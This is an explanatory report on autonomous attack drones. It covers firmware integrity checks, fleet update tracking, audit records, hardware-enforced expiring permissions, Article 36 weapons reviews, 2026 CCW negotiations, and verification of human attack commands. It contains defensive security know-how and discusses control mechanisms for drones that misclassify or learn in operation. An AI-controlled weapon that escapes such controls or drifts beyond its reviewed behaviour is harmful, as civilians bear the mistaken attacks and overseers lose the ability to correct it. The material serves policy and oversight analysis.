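An authority that approves version 8 of the hypothetical drone's firmware still has to find out which drones run it. Cryptography can show, almost with certainty, whether a drone holds exactly the approved files, but it takes trials, proofs and reviews to show whether those files make the drone behave acceptably. A drone that passes the cryptographic check may still attack tractors, and one with a better but unapproved network would fail it.

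### Fingerprints and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different values. If one of the drone's 10 million weights changes from 31 to 32, about half of the 256 bits change. A simple checksum, such as the sum of all the bytes, would stay the same if two weights swapped places. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the files can be treated as identical.

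The hash has to cover the whole version. If engineers hash the code and weights but leave out the settings, an officer could add trucks to the target list without changing the hash. Camera calibration differs from drone to drone, so engineers should hash it separately. Otherwise, drones running the same version would have different hashes.

A hash doesn't reveal who made a file, so the manufacturer adds a digital signature, which it creates by processing the firmware image's hash with a secret key. The drone stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

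*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use signatures for updates. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published it (RFC 9019) as information rather than as a standard. It concerns small networked devices such as sensors, but much of it applies to a drone. Each update has a manifest, a signed description of which devices the update is for, where to store it and how recent it is. A device can also require two signatures, one from the firmware's author and one from the operator. If a drone required signatures from both the manufacturer and the certifying authority, neither could install new weights alone.

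A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed the file. If an intruder alters the weights before the manufacturer signs them, the drone will accept the altered weights. Moran and colleagues warn that an update is essentially "authorized remote code execution", so a weakness in the update process can give an attacker control of the device.

### Start-up checks and attestation

Someone could change the stored files after installation, so the drone should check them every time it starts. In secure boot, code in permanent memory checks the bootloader, the program that decides which firmware to run. The bootloader then checks the operating system and the main program, and the main program checks the weights and settings. Each part is used only if it passes its check.

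All verification depends on the permanent code, which nobody can correct later. Moran and colleagues recommend that this code use signatures that quantum computers could not forge. In 2021 they estimated that, in the worst case, quantum computers could break common signatures by about 2030. Such signatures matter more for weapons than for most household devices because a weapon can spend decades in storage.

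Secure boot checks files only at start-up. An attacker who later exploited a flaw in the radio software could change the weights in working memory while the stored file still matched its hash.

Attestation lets a ground station check what a drone has loaded. A security chip in the drone keeps a number m and updates it with the hash of each part that loads:

m_new = H(m_old, hash of the next part)

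Here H is the hash function, and the final m depends on every part and on the loading order. The ground station sends the drone a random number, and the chip signs m together with that number. The station then checks the signature and compares m with the value for version 8. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. But anyone who extracts the chip's key can fake an answer, so an army can trust attestation from its own drones more than from a rival's.

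### Old versions and failed updates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) in 2018. They cover computers in general, and their aims are to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect such changes and recover from attacks. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* gives hash checks as an example of detection.

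According to a summary by AMI, a firmware company, the guidelines call a platform "protected" if it meets the protection requirements, even if it cannot fully repair itself. A "recoverable" platform can detect and repair damage, and a "resilient" one meets all the requirements. A drone that refuses to start when it detects altered weights is safe but cannot be used, so without recovery, an enemy could ground a fleet just by corrupting its firmware.

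Old versions are also dangerous because their signatures remain valid. An attacker could reinstall version 5 to exploit a flaw that version 6 corrected. Moran and colleagues therefore put a sequence number in each manifest, so the device can refuse firmware older than what it is running. The drone would record the highest number it has accepted, using memory that an attacker cannot reset.

This protection can prevent recovery from a failed update. If a new version fails to start, the bootloader needs another valid image, and the one on the drone is usually the previous version. Engineers can solve this by raising the stored number only after the new version has started and passed a self-test.

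If version 8 misclassifies vehicles and commanders want version 7 back, the drone will reject the old files until the manufacturer signs them again with a higher sequence number. The highest number then no longer belongs to the newest network, so records should identify versions by hash.

### One update across a fleet

Suppose an army has 400 drones, all running version 7. It releases version 8, which can recognise armoured personnel carriers with painted stripes. Of the drones, 250 are in depots with a network connection, 90 are at the front, where the enemy jams the radio, and 60 are in sealed containers on a ship.

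In the architecture from Moran and colleagues, a program called a status tracker notifies devices of an update and records which have installed it. In the first week, 244 depot drones install version 8. The other six fail to start it and return to version 7. A memory stick can also carry the manifest and image together, so a courier takes one to the front, where technicians update 50 drones.

On day 20, testers find that version 8 gives road-repair trucks with warning stripes a score of 0.95 as carriers. Engineers release a corrected version 9 on day 30, and within five days all the depot drones have it. Meanwhile, a technician at the front who has not heard about the fault uses the old memory stick to update another 25 drones.

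| | Version 7 | Version 8 | Version 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 7 | 106 | 294 | 0 |
| Day 35 | 75 | 75 | 250 |
| Day 35, according to the status tracker | 150 | 0 | 250 |

The tracker lists all 150 drones at the front and on the ship under version 7 because they were running it when they last reported. This is wrong for half of them, the half with the dangerous fault. The tracker also cannot distinguish a drone that is out of contact from one that the enemy has shot down.

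Version 8 passed every cryptographic check. It had valid signatures and a higher number than version 7, so the drones correctly accepted it. A launch tablet could read each drone's hash before take-off and compare it with a list of permitted versions, but that list can also be out of date.

Several firmware versions will often be in use at once, even without jamming. Moran and colleagues list long supply chains and possible recertification among the obstacles to timely updates. Crews who have learned which mistakes one version makes may therefore launch a drone whose version makes different ones.

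### Records for reconstructing an attack

Suppose one of the 75 drones with version 8 destroys a road-repair truck. An auditor who wants to know why needs five kinds of record:

| Record | What it contains | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hashes of the code, weights and settings | The drone ran version 8, although the tracker listed version 7 |
| Training data | Pictures, labels and their sources | Thousands of striped carriers but hardly any repair trucks |
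| Build tools | The exact programs that trained, compressed and packed the network | Compression raised the truck's score from 0.89 to 0.95 |
| Sensor log | Pictures, positions, times and scores | The score stayed at 0.95 for ten frames |
| Operator commands | The box on the map, target list and launch time | The box included a main road |

With the right version and the original pictures, the auditor can replay the decision on the same type of chip. If the truck scores 0.95 again, the network's classification explains the attack. If it scores 0.60, the log may be incomplete, the version record may be wrong, or something may have altered the weights in memory during the flight.

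The sensor log is hard to preserve because the drone destroys itself. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up about 1.2 megabytes, so a 40-minute flight at 30 frames per second produces 88 gigabytes, far too much to transmit. The ten frames that triggered the attack take up only 12 megabytes. If the final approach lasts 17 seconds and the radio carries one megabit per second, the drone can send about 2 megabytes before impact. It would have to compress the pictures about sixfold, which would probably change some pixels, so the replayed score might differ slightly from the original. Jamming could prevent the drone from sending anything.

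Software records exist before launch, so they should be easier to keep, and the Pentagon's 2026 software instruction requires some of them. But the supplier may have kept the source code and delivered only the finished firmware image. Even an army that has the source code may be unable to show it to an outside auditor if it lacks data rights, the legal permission to use, change or share technical material.

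Source code is also less useful without the old build tools. An auditor checks that it matches the installed image by rebuilding the image and comparing the hashes, but a newer compiler can produce a different image from the same source. If the camera driver's supplier closed ten years ago, nobody may have the right compiler or know which options the supplier used. Moran and colleagues list problems that technical standards don't fully cover, including how to get critical fixes after a vendor goes out of business.

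Rebuilding the weights is harder still, because even with the same pictures and the same random starting numbers, a training computer may add numbers in a different order. The tiny rounding differences grow over many steps, so the new weights have a different hash. Engineers can often force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but they have to do so during the original training. Otherwise, an auditor can retrain the network and compare its behaviour with the installed network's, but a match does not prove that the installed weights came from the listed pictures.

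### Inventories of software, models and data

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. If researchers find a flaw in a library that unpacks compressed pictures, an army can search these lists for the library and find every affected drone. Without them, it has to examine each firmware image or ask each supplier.

SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used inventory formats, now cover models and datasets. For the drone, an entry could include the hash of the weights, the earlier network it was built from, the training and test pictures, and the compression method. If someone later discovered that 2,000 pictures of tractors were labelled "tank", the army could find every version trained on them.

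The inventory would not show whether the wrong labels made any of those versions attack tractors, so engineers would still have to test each one. The supplier, who writes the inventory, could also leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose. A hash can tie an entry to a particular file, but it cannot reveal that an entry is missing.

### Analysing firmware without source code

If the source code is missing, auditors have to work from the finished image. Language models have recently made this more practical.

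*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FirmHive, a system of AI agents that searches firmware for security flaws. One agent looks at the whole firmware image and creates others to examine particular folders, files and functions. Those agents can create more, and all of them save their findings in a shared memory. This helps the system trace a flaw across several files, for example from a web form through a script to a dangerous command in a program.

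The researchers tested FirmHive on the Karonte collection of real firmware, which was also used to test earlier tools. FirmHive found 1,802 vulnerabilities, about 1.5 times as many as the best earlier tools, with a precision of 71%, so roughly three in ten of its reports were false alarms. Precision doesn't count the flaws that a tool misses, so a short list of findings doesn't prove that firmware is secure. The tests also included identifying the versions of third-party components, which could help an army write an inventory for old firmware that has none.

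Other tools run the firmware in an emulator. This often fails because the firmware waits for hardware that isn't there. *FIRMCURE* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to find and fix such problems. In one example, a camera's firmware waited endlessly for a missing file, and creating it solved the problem. In another, a router's program stopped because hardware was missing, and the suggested fix was to skip the instructions that depended on it.

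FirmCure opened a network port on all 21 firmware images tested, which came from ten manufacturers. Network services responded to requests on 19 of them. The tool reproduced ten known flaws and found five new ones.

Both sets of results come from the tools' own developers and concern devices such as routers and cameras. FirmCure works only with Linux-based firmware, so it would not run an autopilot that uses a small real-time system. It may also replace the kernel and bypass hardware checks. An auditor could still look for flaws in a web page after these changes, but would learn little about a timing fault between the drone's camera and its tracker.

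The same tools can help an enemy who captures a drone. Encrypting the firmware image makes this harder, but an outside auditor then needs the key.

Even a perfect code analyser would reveal little about the weights, because it checks the code for flaws such as a path from untrusted input to a dangerous command. If engineers replaced version 7's weights with version 8's, the code and the analyser's findings would stay the same, even though the drone would now attack repair trucks. An analyser could still help keep the approved version on the drone by finding a hard-coded password that lets an intruder replace the weights.

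### Withdrawing permission through hardware

In the fleet example, the army cannot recall the 75 drones running version 8 because they are out of contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control system for AI agents that could help in this situation. The proposal mostly concerns business and government, but it also covers military systems.

In the scheme Blycha and colleagues describe, the army would register each drone together with a record of the state of its model. An officer would approve a mission plan that combined ordinary orders with rules a computer can check, such as the permitted area, period and target classes. A separate chip in the drone would store these rules and block any manoeuvre that broke them, with or without a radio link. If the army withdrew its permission, its message would trigger a hardware stop when it reached the drone.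 If the message never arrived, the permission would still end at the limits set in the plan. The example they use is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

A shorter permission stops a banned version sooner but makes the drones easier to disable by jamming. Suppose permission lasts 72 hours and renews whenever a drone makes contact. If the army bans version 8 just after a drone has renewed, that drone can keep attacking for almost three days. If the drones' last renewals were spread evenly over the 72 hours before the ban and none makes contact again, half of them still have permission 36 hours after it. A six-hour permission would limit attacks to the first six hours after the ban, but an enemy could then disable the drones by jamming their radios for six hours. Like a runtime monitor, the chip also needs reliable time and position data.

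A rule about target classes offers limited protection, because the chip would probably have to rely on the drone's network for the class. If version 8 labels a repair truck as a carrier, attacking the truck satisfies the rule. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the rules work only as well as they are drafted. Their design treats unauthorised learning as a reason to withdraw permission, but it detects a changed model only at the next scheduled check, so a drone that learned in operation could attack the wrong vehicle before then.

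Under the proposal, certain attacks can require approval from the systems of two officers. Approving each attack separately would require a working link to the drone, while approval given before launch could not account for what the drone found later.

Attackers could target the stop mechanism, because gaining control of it would let them disable the whole fleet. The mechanism also has to leave the drone in a safe state. Cutting power to the motors would drop a live warhead on whatever was below, so the chip should hand control to a fallback controller like the one used with a runtime monitor.

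No results from a working weapon support the design. Blycha and colleagues cite a provisional patent application by the company LexChip for the hardware. They list a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

An army could adopt expiring permissions without the rest of the system. Before each renewal, a ground station would use attestation to check the drone's hash, and from day 20 it would refuse to renew permissions for drones running version 8. This would stop the faulty drones within one permission period, provided that testers had found the fault and the ground station had received the new list.

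## When a changed weapon needs a new legal review

Even when a drone is confirmed to run an approved version, it may be unlawful for an army to use it. Many states have a duty to check a new weapon against international law before they field it. If the hypothetical drone gets a new network every month, their lawyers need to know whether each version counts as a new weapon, and they disagree about how much a weapon has to change to count as new.

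### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of the weapon, so it applies to a state that buys a drone as well as to one that builds it. A drone might be lawful over open desert, where it meets only tanks, but unlawful near a town, and the reviewers should record both findings.

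The article leaves the review procedure to each state. Only a handful of states are publicly known to conduct such reviews, although Boulanin and Verbruggen called the duty to do so the only binding mechanism for making states assess new kinds of weapon. The duty binds only parties to the Protocol, unless it has also become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. The small number of states known to conduct reviews counts against that, because customary law depends on what states generally do.

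The United States never joined the Protocol, but it reviewed weapons before the Protocol existed and still does so under its own Law of War Program. In *Compliance by Design II* (2026), published by West Point's Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako calls the American process "Article 36-equivalent". He writes that US policy requires a system to behave predictably "in some or all circumstances". However, that phrase comes from Article 36, which uses it to describe when a weapon's use would be unlawful, not how predictable the weapon must be.

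### Why a review depends on the version

When lawyers review a rifle, they ask whether its bullets cause needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a particular target. They don't ask whom the soldier will shoot, because the soldier has to follow the law in each attack. The drone's network does part of the soldier's job, so the lawyers also have to ask whether the drone can tell military vehicles from civilian ones in the places where the army plans to use it. Replacing the network therefore changes what the lawyers reviewed, unlike giving a rifle to another soldier.

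Legal reviewers' evidence comes from trials of one version. In the earlier fleet example, version 8 gave road-repair trucks with warning stripes a score of 0.95 as carriers. A favourable legal opinion on version 7 would still be correct about that version, but the army no longer launches drones that run it. The Lieber Institute notes that reviewers rarely had this problem in the past because they mostly dealt with hardware and with software that stayed the same after fielding.

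Lawyers also lack an agreed standard for the drone's accuracy. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged attackers by whether they had a "reasonable belief" that a target was military, and at least two states require "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Neither phrase translates into an error rate. Some lawyers would require a machine to do at least as well as a trained person. Others would set a separate reliability requirement for each legal rule, based on how a failure would affect compliance with it.

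Whether an update passes can depend on whether the standard is human performance or a fixed limit. In the retraining example, the share of civilian vehicles that could draw an attack rose from 1% to 2.25%. If trained operators would wrongly attack 3% of the same vehicles, both versions meet the human standard. Under a fixed limit of 2%, only the old version passes.

### Which changes make the drone a new weapon

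The ICRC interprets "new" in Article 36 broadly, to cover both existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function and weapons modified after passing a review. The second category has no threshold for the size of the modification, so taken literally it includes a weapon that has received a one-line code patch. The states known to conduct reviews generally look for a change in the weapon's behaviour that could matter legally.

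A lawyer can look for such a change in the weapon's function, its expected effects or its intended use. The answers differ for the drone's four kinds of change:

| Change | Function | Expected effects | Intended use | New review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the camera's timestamps | Same | Fewer shots behind moving vehicles | Same | Probably not, if tests find no other effect |
| Retrain for tanks with nets and cages | Same on paper | Different vehicles may draw an attack | Same | Disputed |
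| Add trucks to the target list | Same software, new kind of target | Much more danger to civilians | Different | Yes |
| Learn in operation | May drift | Unknown in advance | Same | Disputed |

Judging whether the retrained drone is a new weapon by its effects fits the purpose of a review better than looking only at its function, because the law protects people from what a weapon does, regardless of how its specification describes it. The drone still finds and attacks tanks and armoured personnel carriers, so by function alone it isn't new. But the new network, unlike the old one, would also treat the 60 civilian vehicles in the test pictures as targets.

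If the need for a new review depends on whether a weapon's effects have changed, nobody knows whether an update needs one until testers compare the two versions. Armies could run a short legal check of every version's test results and hold a full review only if the results are worse than those the last review relied on. The comparison should cover each condition separately. If dangerous errors move from dusk to midday dust, the total can fall while the lawyers still rely on an instruction not to launch at dusk, which does not prevent the new errors.

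Lawyers also disagree about whether changing the target list requires a new review. Weapons reviews traditionally left out the rules on choosing targets, so a lawyer who keeps to that scope could treat adding trucks as a commander's decision. That scope works for a rifle, because its user looks at each target. But nobody confirms the drone's strikes, so many lawyers argue that reviews of autonomous weapons must cover targeting rules too. On that view, adding trucks requires a new review. Lowering the required score from 0.90 to 0.80 probably does too, because it makes mistaken attacks more likely even though the drone's function and purpose stay the same.

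### Weapons that learn in operation

Engineers can give a retrained network a version number and test it before anyone installs it. If a drone learns in operation, its network changes without a pause for testing. On a plain reading of Article 36, lawyers would have to foresee, before the drone is fielded, every legally important thing it might learn. They would need to know what it will encounter, how its training program will change the weights in response and how the enemy will try to mislead it. They can do this only for very limited kinds of learning.

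Many lawyers and military advisers therefore propose repeated reviews in the field. Lawyers would approve the drone's initial state for a limited set of situations, developers would monitor its behaviour, and reviewers would examine it again at intervals. The proposal fits the duty to review modified weapons, because learning can change a weapon as much as an engineer can. It would also help armies meet a separate duty under the Protocol to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military.

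Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them, so a review in June of what a drone learned in May comes too late for people it wrongly attacked in between. There is a good legal argument that repeated reviews satisfy the article only if each one covers the drone's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next. The drone's learning has to be limited more tightly when what it might learn carries a greater legal risk.

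Suppose lawyers accept a dangerous error rate of up to 2%, a drone starts at 1%, and learning can raise the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points per flight hour. The next review is due after

(2 − 1) / 0.1 = 10 flight hours

Each drone learns different things, so each needs its own reviews. If 400 drones each fly one hour a day, the army needs 40 reviews a day. Flight trials could not keep up. To support a 2% limit on its error rate, a drone must complete 150 encounters without an error, which takes 7.5 flight hours at 20 vehicles an hour. A drone with a true error rate of 1% would fail that test nearly four times in five. Testing on stored pictures is much quicker, but the pictures may not resemble the place where the drone has been learning. The army would also have to get experts and equipment to units in combat.

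The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the example, because nobody knows how to guarantee such a limit for a network that classifies camera images. Even *SafeAdapt*'s method could not guarantee one, because it preserves only properties that engineers have already proved.

Lawyers could reduce the number of reviews by separating harmless improvements from legally important changes. If a drone learns to aim further ahead of a moving tank, it pursues the same goal more efficiently and needs no new review as long as the risk to civilians does not rise. If it learns that tanks are easier to hit when they stop beside a bus, the goal is the same but the risk to civilians is higher, so lawyers must review it again. Learning to recognise civilian vehicles more reliably would be acceptable, but learning to loosen limits that the first review relied on would not.

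It is hard to distinguish changes that need a new review from those that don't when the weapon uses a neural network. Training that improves the recognition of buses can worsen the recognition of tractors, so somebody has to test each change. Boulanin and Verbruggen described research on weapons that would report their own learning, so that users could tell when a new review might be needed. A drone could easily report that 3 million weights had changed, but it would need correctly labelled pictures of green tractors to detect that it now misclassified them as tanks.

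### Fixed ranges and frozen models

Lawyers could review the whole permitted range of learning in advance instead of repeating reviews. This works if the range is small. Suppose the drone may adjust only how far ahead of a moving vehicle it aims, between 0 and 10 metres. Testers can try both ends and many distances in between, and the lawyers can base their decision on the worst result. Testers cannot do the same for 10 million weights. Any range wide enough to let the drone adapt to new camouflage would probably also include networks that attack tractors.

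A state could also bar weapons from learning while in use. Each version would then stay frozen, so the lawyers' findings would still describe the installed network. Until engineers issued an update, however, a drone would repeat a mistake it might have learned to avoid. A frozen network can also become more dangerous when the season or the enemy's behaviour changes, so lawyers would still need to revisit their findings.

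Barring learning during use seems the better rule for a drone that attacks without human confirmation. Engineers can still collect pictures from the front and retrain the network at home. The army adapts more slowly this way, but lawyers can examine each new version before anyone launches a drone with it.

### Software design and the evidence for a review

How engineers build the software largely determines what lawyers can learn about it. Mako argues that a review depends on whether the software is predictable and whether people can understand its decisions and trace them afterwards. One obstacle he lists is that companies keep many algorithms secret, which limits what government reviewers can examine. He adds that updates sent by radio can arrive so often that records fall behind, and that jamming can disrupt the sensors in ways that are hard to test.

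His remedies include runtime monitors, displays that explain the software's choices, and records that connect simulations with flights. The US Air Force has a government-owned standard, A-GRA, for connecting autonomy software from different companies to different aircraft. According to the Lieber Institute, A-GRA's common interfaces produce performance data that reviewers can trace. In a February 2026 test, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew a YFQ-42A drone for four hours while a ground operator gave high-level commands. In April, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between autonomy software from three companies during a three-hour flight.

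Such a standard could let the Air Force keep an aircraft while replacing a program that failed its legal review. But if an aircraft can change programs mid-flight, the lawyers have to review each program and the handover between them. The two flights tested control and compatibility, so they provide little evidence that any of the software can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Mako cites no completed legal review of the software.

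### The UN expert group's elements

States discuss rules for autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts finished three years of work on the subject in September 2026 and adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument. The United Nations dates the adoption to 4 September and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. (The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", which probably explains the difference.)

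The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains provisions on most of the questions above:

| Subject | What states should do under the draft | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test and evaluate the weapon, including with realistic simulations | Simulate the dust and traffic at the front |
| Legal review | Determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances | Review it before buying or fielding it |
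| Modification | Review changes with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or expected effects | Review the addition of trucks, and retraining that puts more civilian vehicles at risk |
| Learning | Ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | Stop it from changing the box on the map or the target list |

The provision on modification covers changes to a weapon's effects as well as its functions, so a state could not avoid a review just because the retrained drone still does the same job. But the provision sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" change, so engineers and lawyers could disagree about whether 60 new dangerous errors in 4,000 pictures of civilian vehicles would qualify.

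The provision on learning has a larger gap. If the drone learned on its own to classify a certain tractor as a tank, its target list would still read "tanks and armoured personnel carriers". Arguably no mission parameter would have changed, although the drone would now attack tractors. The draft's separate prohibition on using weapons whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires might apply instead.

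These phrases show the group's approach but may not be its final wording. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists later drafts from June, July and September. On 3 September the chair explained that the latest draft used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. "Material" seems little clearer when applied to retraining. The next day the chair said for the record that a system still counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it, as the drone does.

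The wording of the provisions also became stronger. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct reviews and tests "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the pro-treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked the group to delete the phrase about legal obligations and make the text a binding instrument. By 4 September, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, then declared that each state would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. It added that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as customary law. On this reading, "must" adds no duty for states outside the Protocol. Türkiye also rejected any reading that would require states to share source code or training data.

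Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down". The United States and Russia had several requirements deleted from the draft during about 15 hours of closed talks, according to ynet's *ברית מפתיעה*, a Hebrew-language article based on reporting by The Washington Post. These included requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, and that a human approve targets identified by algorithms before an attack. The predictability requirement would have given lawyers a direct ground for objecting to a drone that learns in operation.

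### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a commentary that favours a treaty, reports that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Anews, an expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

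Earlier in the week, most states had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how the wording weakened during the last night. At about 2:00, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

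Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed the negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October, but that resolution called for negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding.

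Supporters argue that armies already use such weapons and that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC jointly warned in August that "the risks have intensified". Their appeal did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable ones and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A drone that learned without limits would be an obvious candidate for the prohibition on unpredictable weapons.

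The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press. ynet reports that the Trump administration rejects international controls that could hold back innovation. Türkiye had told the expert group that its work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and that references to human control and judgement created no standards beyond existing law.

Existing law requires an army that launches the drone to distinguish civilians from military targets, whether or not a new treaty exists. It covers weapons reviews less well, because Article 36, which requires them, does not bind the United States or Türkiye. A treaty could extend that duty to both countries if they joined, and could state that retraining counts as a modification. It would still need a workable threshold for when a change requires a new review, which the December draft lacked, and a way for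 other states to check that a review had taken place.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to pursue one outside the CCW, where any party can block a decision. They could probably agree on stricter rules outside the CCW, but those rules would bind only the states that joined, and the governments that opposed negotiations in Geneva could stay out.

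## Checking another state's weapons when software can be replaced

A treaty on autonomous weapons would need a way for its parties to check on one another. An army can compare hashes and read logs on its own drones at any time, but foreign inspectors need its permission to do the same, and it can replace the software they inspected as soon as they leave.

### Why inspection alone is not enough

Suppose a treaty allows attack drones only if a person commands each attack. The hypothetical drone would break it, because nobody confirms its strikes. Engineers could make the drone comply by adding a setting that sends its picture to an operator and holds the attack until a command arrives. The argument that nobody could verify such a treaty has four premises:

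1. The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself.
2. The difference lies in the software.
3. States will not let foreign inspectors read that software.
4. Even if they did, they could install another version afterwards.

A drone can have both remote-controlled and autonomous modes. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that converting from one to the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They also expected that armies would have to test a powerful autonomous weapon extensively, which would be hard to hide. Testing would be easier to hide if an army could run its network on remote-controlled drones without letting it control them, because those flights would look ordinary from outside.

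Inspectors could check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles without examining software, because they can see bomb bays and missile mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024). *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests narrower bans, such as one on all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

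The claim that states will refuse inspectors is a political prediction. States have accepted intrusive inspections of other weapons, as CNAS points out, but those inspectors had something physical to measure, and autonomy has no comparable signature. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside. Only the SS-20 was illegal under a 1987 treaty, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted.

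*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) reports another common objection, that even well-documented code is hard to read and a state could deliberately obscure it. For this treaty, inspectors would need to know whether any instruction lets the drone attack without an operator's command. Engineers write that part by hand, so inspectors would not have to understand the network's weights. However, the instruction could be anywhere in the code, so they would have to search all of it.

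The strongest part of the argument is that software can be replaced. In the earlier fleet example, an army updated 244 drones in a week. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator quoted in Mittelsteadt's report on AI verification (discussed below), considered verification effective if it detected any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. Inspections every six months would fail that standard if an army could convert its drones in a week.

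### Sealed records of who gave the command

Gubrud and Altmann concluded that inspectors should check attacks after they happen, instead of trying to prove beforehand that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Each state would record every attack by a remote-controlled weapon and keep the records. An international treaty organisation would hold only a hash of each record, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file is changed.

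The record would contain the video and other data the operator saw, the commands the console received, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also identify the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps through physical keys needed to operate the weapon. A sealed device at the console, called a "glass box" because its design would be public, would store a hash of the record with the time of the attack command. A second box on the weapon would detect when it launched a missile or fired a gun, and store the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.

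Immediately after the attack, the console would send its hash and time to the weapon's box. Finding them there would show that the console had been in contact with the weapon. Inspectors would visit regularly to download the hashes and check that the boxes worked.

In Altmann's more detailed 2024 version, a state could collect hashes on a national server, from which the organisation would download them over a secure link. The organisation could request the records of randomly chosen attacks as well as suspicious ones. It would wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. Weapons that destroy themselves, such as the hypothetical drone, would send their data to the control station before impact, and the station would compute both hashes.

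### One disputed strike

Suppose a neighbouring state complains that one of these drones destroyed a road-repair truck without any human command. The army says that an operator ordered the attack. Eight months later, the organisation asks for the record, which contains these times:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | The drone sends a picture of the truck | Video from the console |
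| 14:02:31.0 | The operator marks the truck as the target | Console log and view of the operator's hands |
| 14:02:36.0 | The operator gives the attack command | Console log, hash and time stamp |
| 14:02:36.4 | The drone begins its dive | Data the drone sent before impact |
| 14:02:53.4 | The drone hits the truck | The last signal from the drone |

The organisation computes the hashes of the files it receives and finds that they match the hashes it downloaded months ago. The army has therefore not changed the files since then, and they record a command 0.4 seconds before the dive. If the army had no hash for that afternoon, or the files did not match, the neighbour's complaint would look much stronger.

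The recorded order of events is reliable only if the clocks agree. If the drone's clock were half a second behind, the record would put the dive 0.1 seconds before the command, and a lawful attack would look autonomous. If the clock were ahead, it could hide a real violation by putting an autonomous dive after the command. The treaty would therefore have to limit the difference between the clocks to well under the usual delay between command and attack.

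Even a perfect record would not show that the attack was lawful. The operator may have mistaken the truck for an armoured personnel carrier, or accepted the network's suggestion without checking it. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants without relying on machine target recognition, which is a much stricter rule than requiring a command. The records could help enforce it by showing how long operators looked at each picture. If an operator approved 200 attacks after about a second each, that would suggest the operator had relied on the network.

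### Forgery, lost drones, secrecy and refusal

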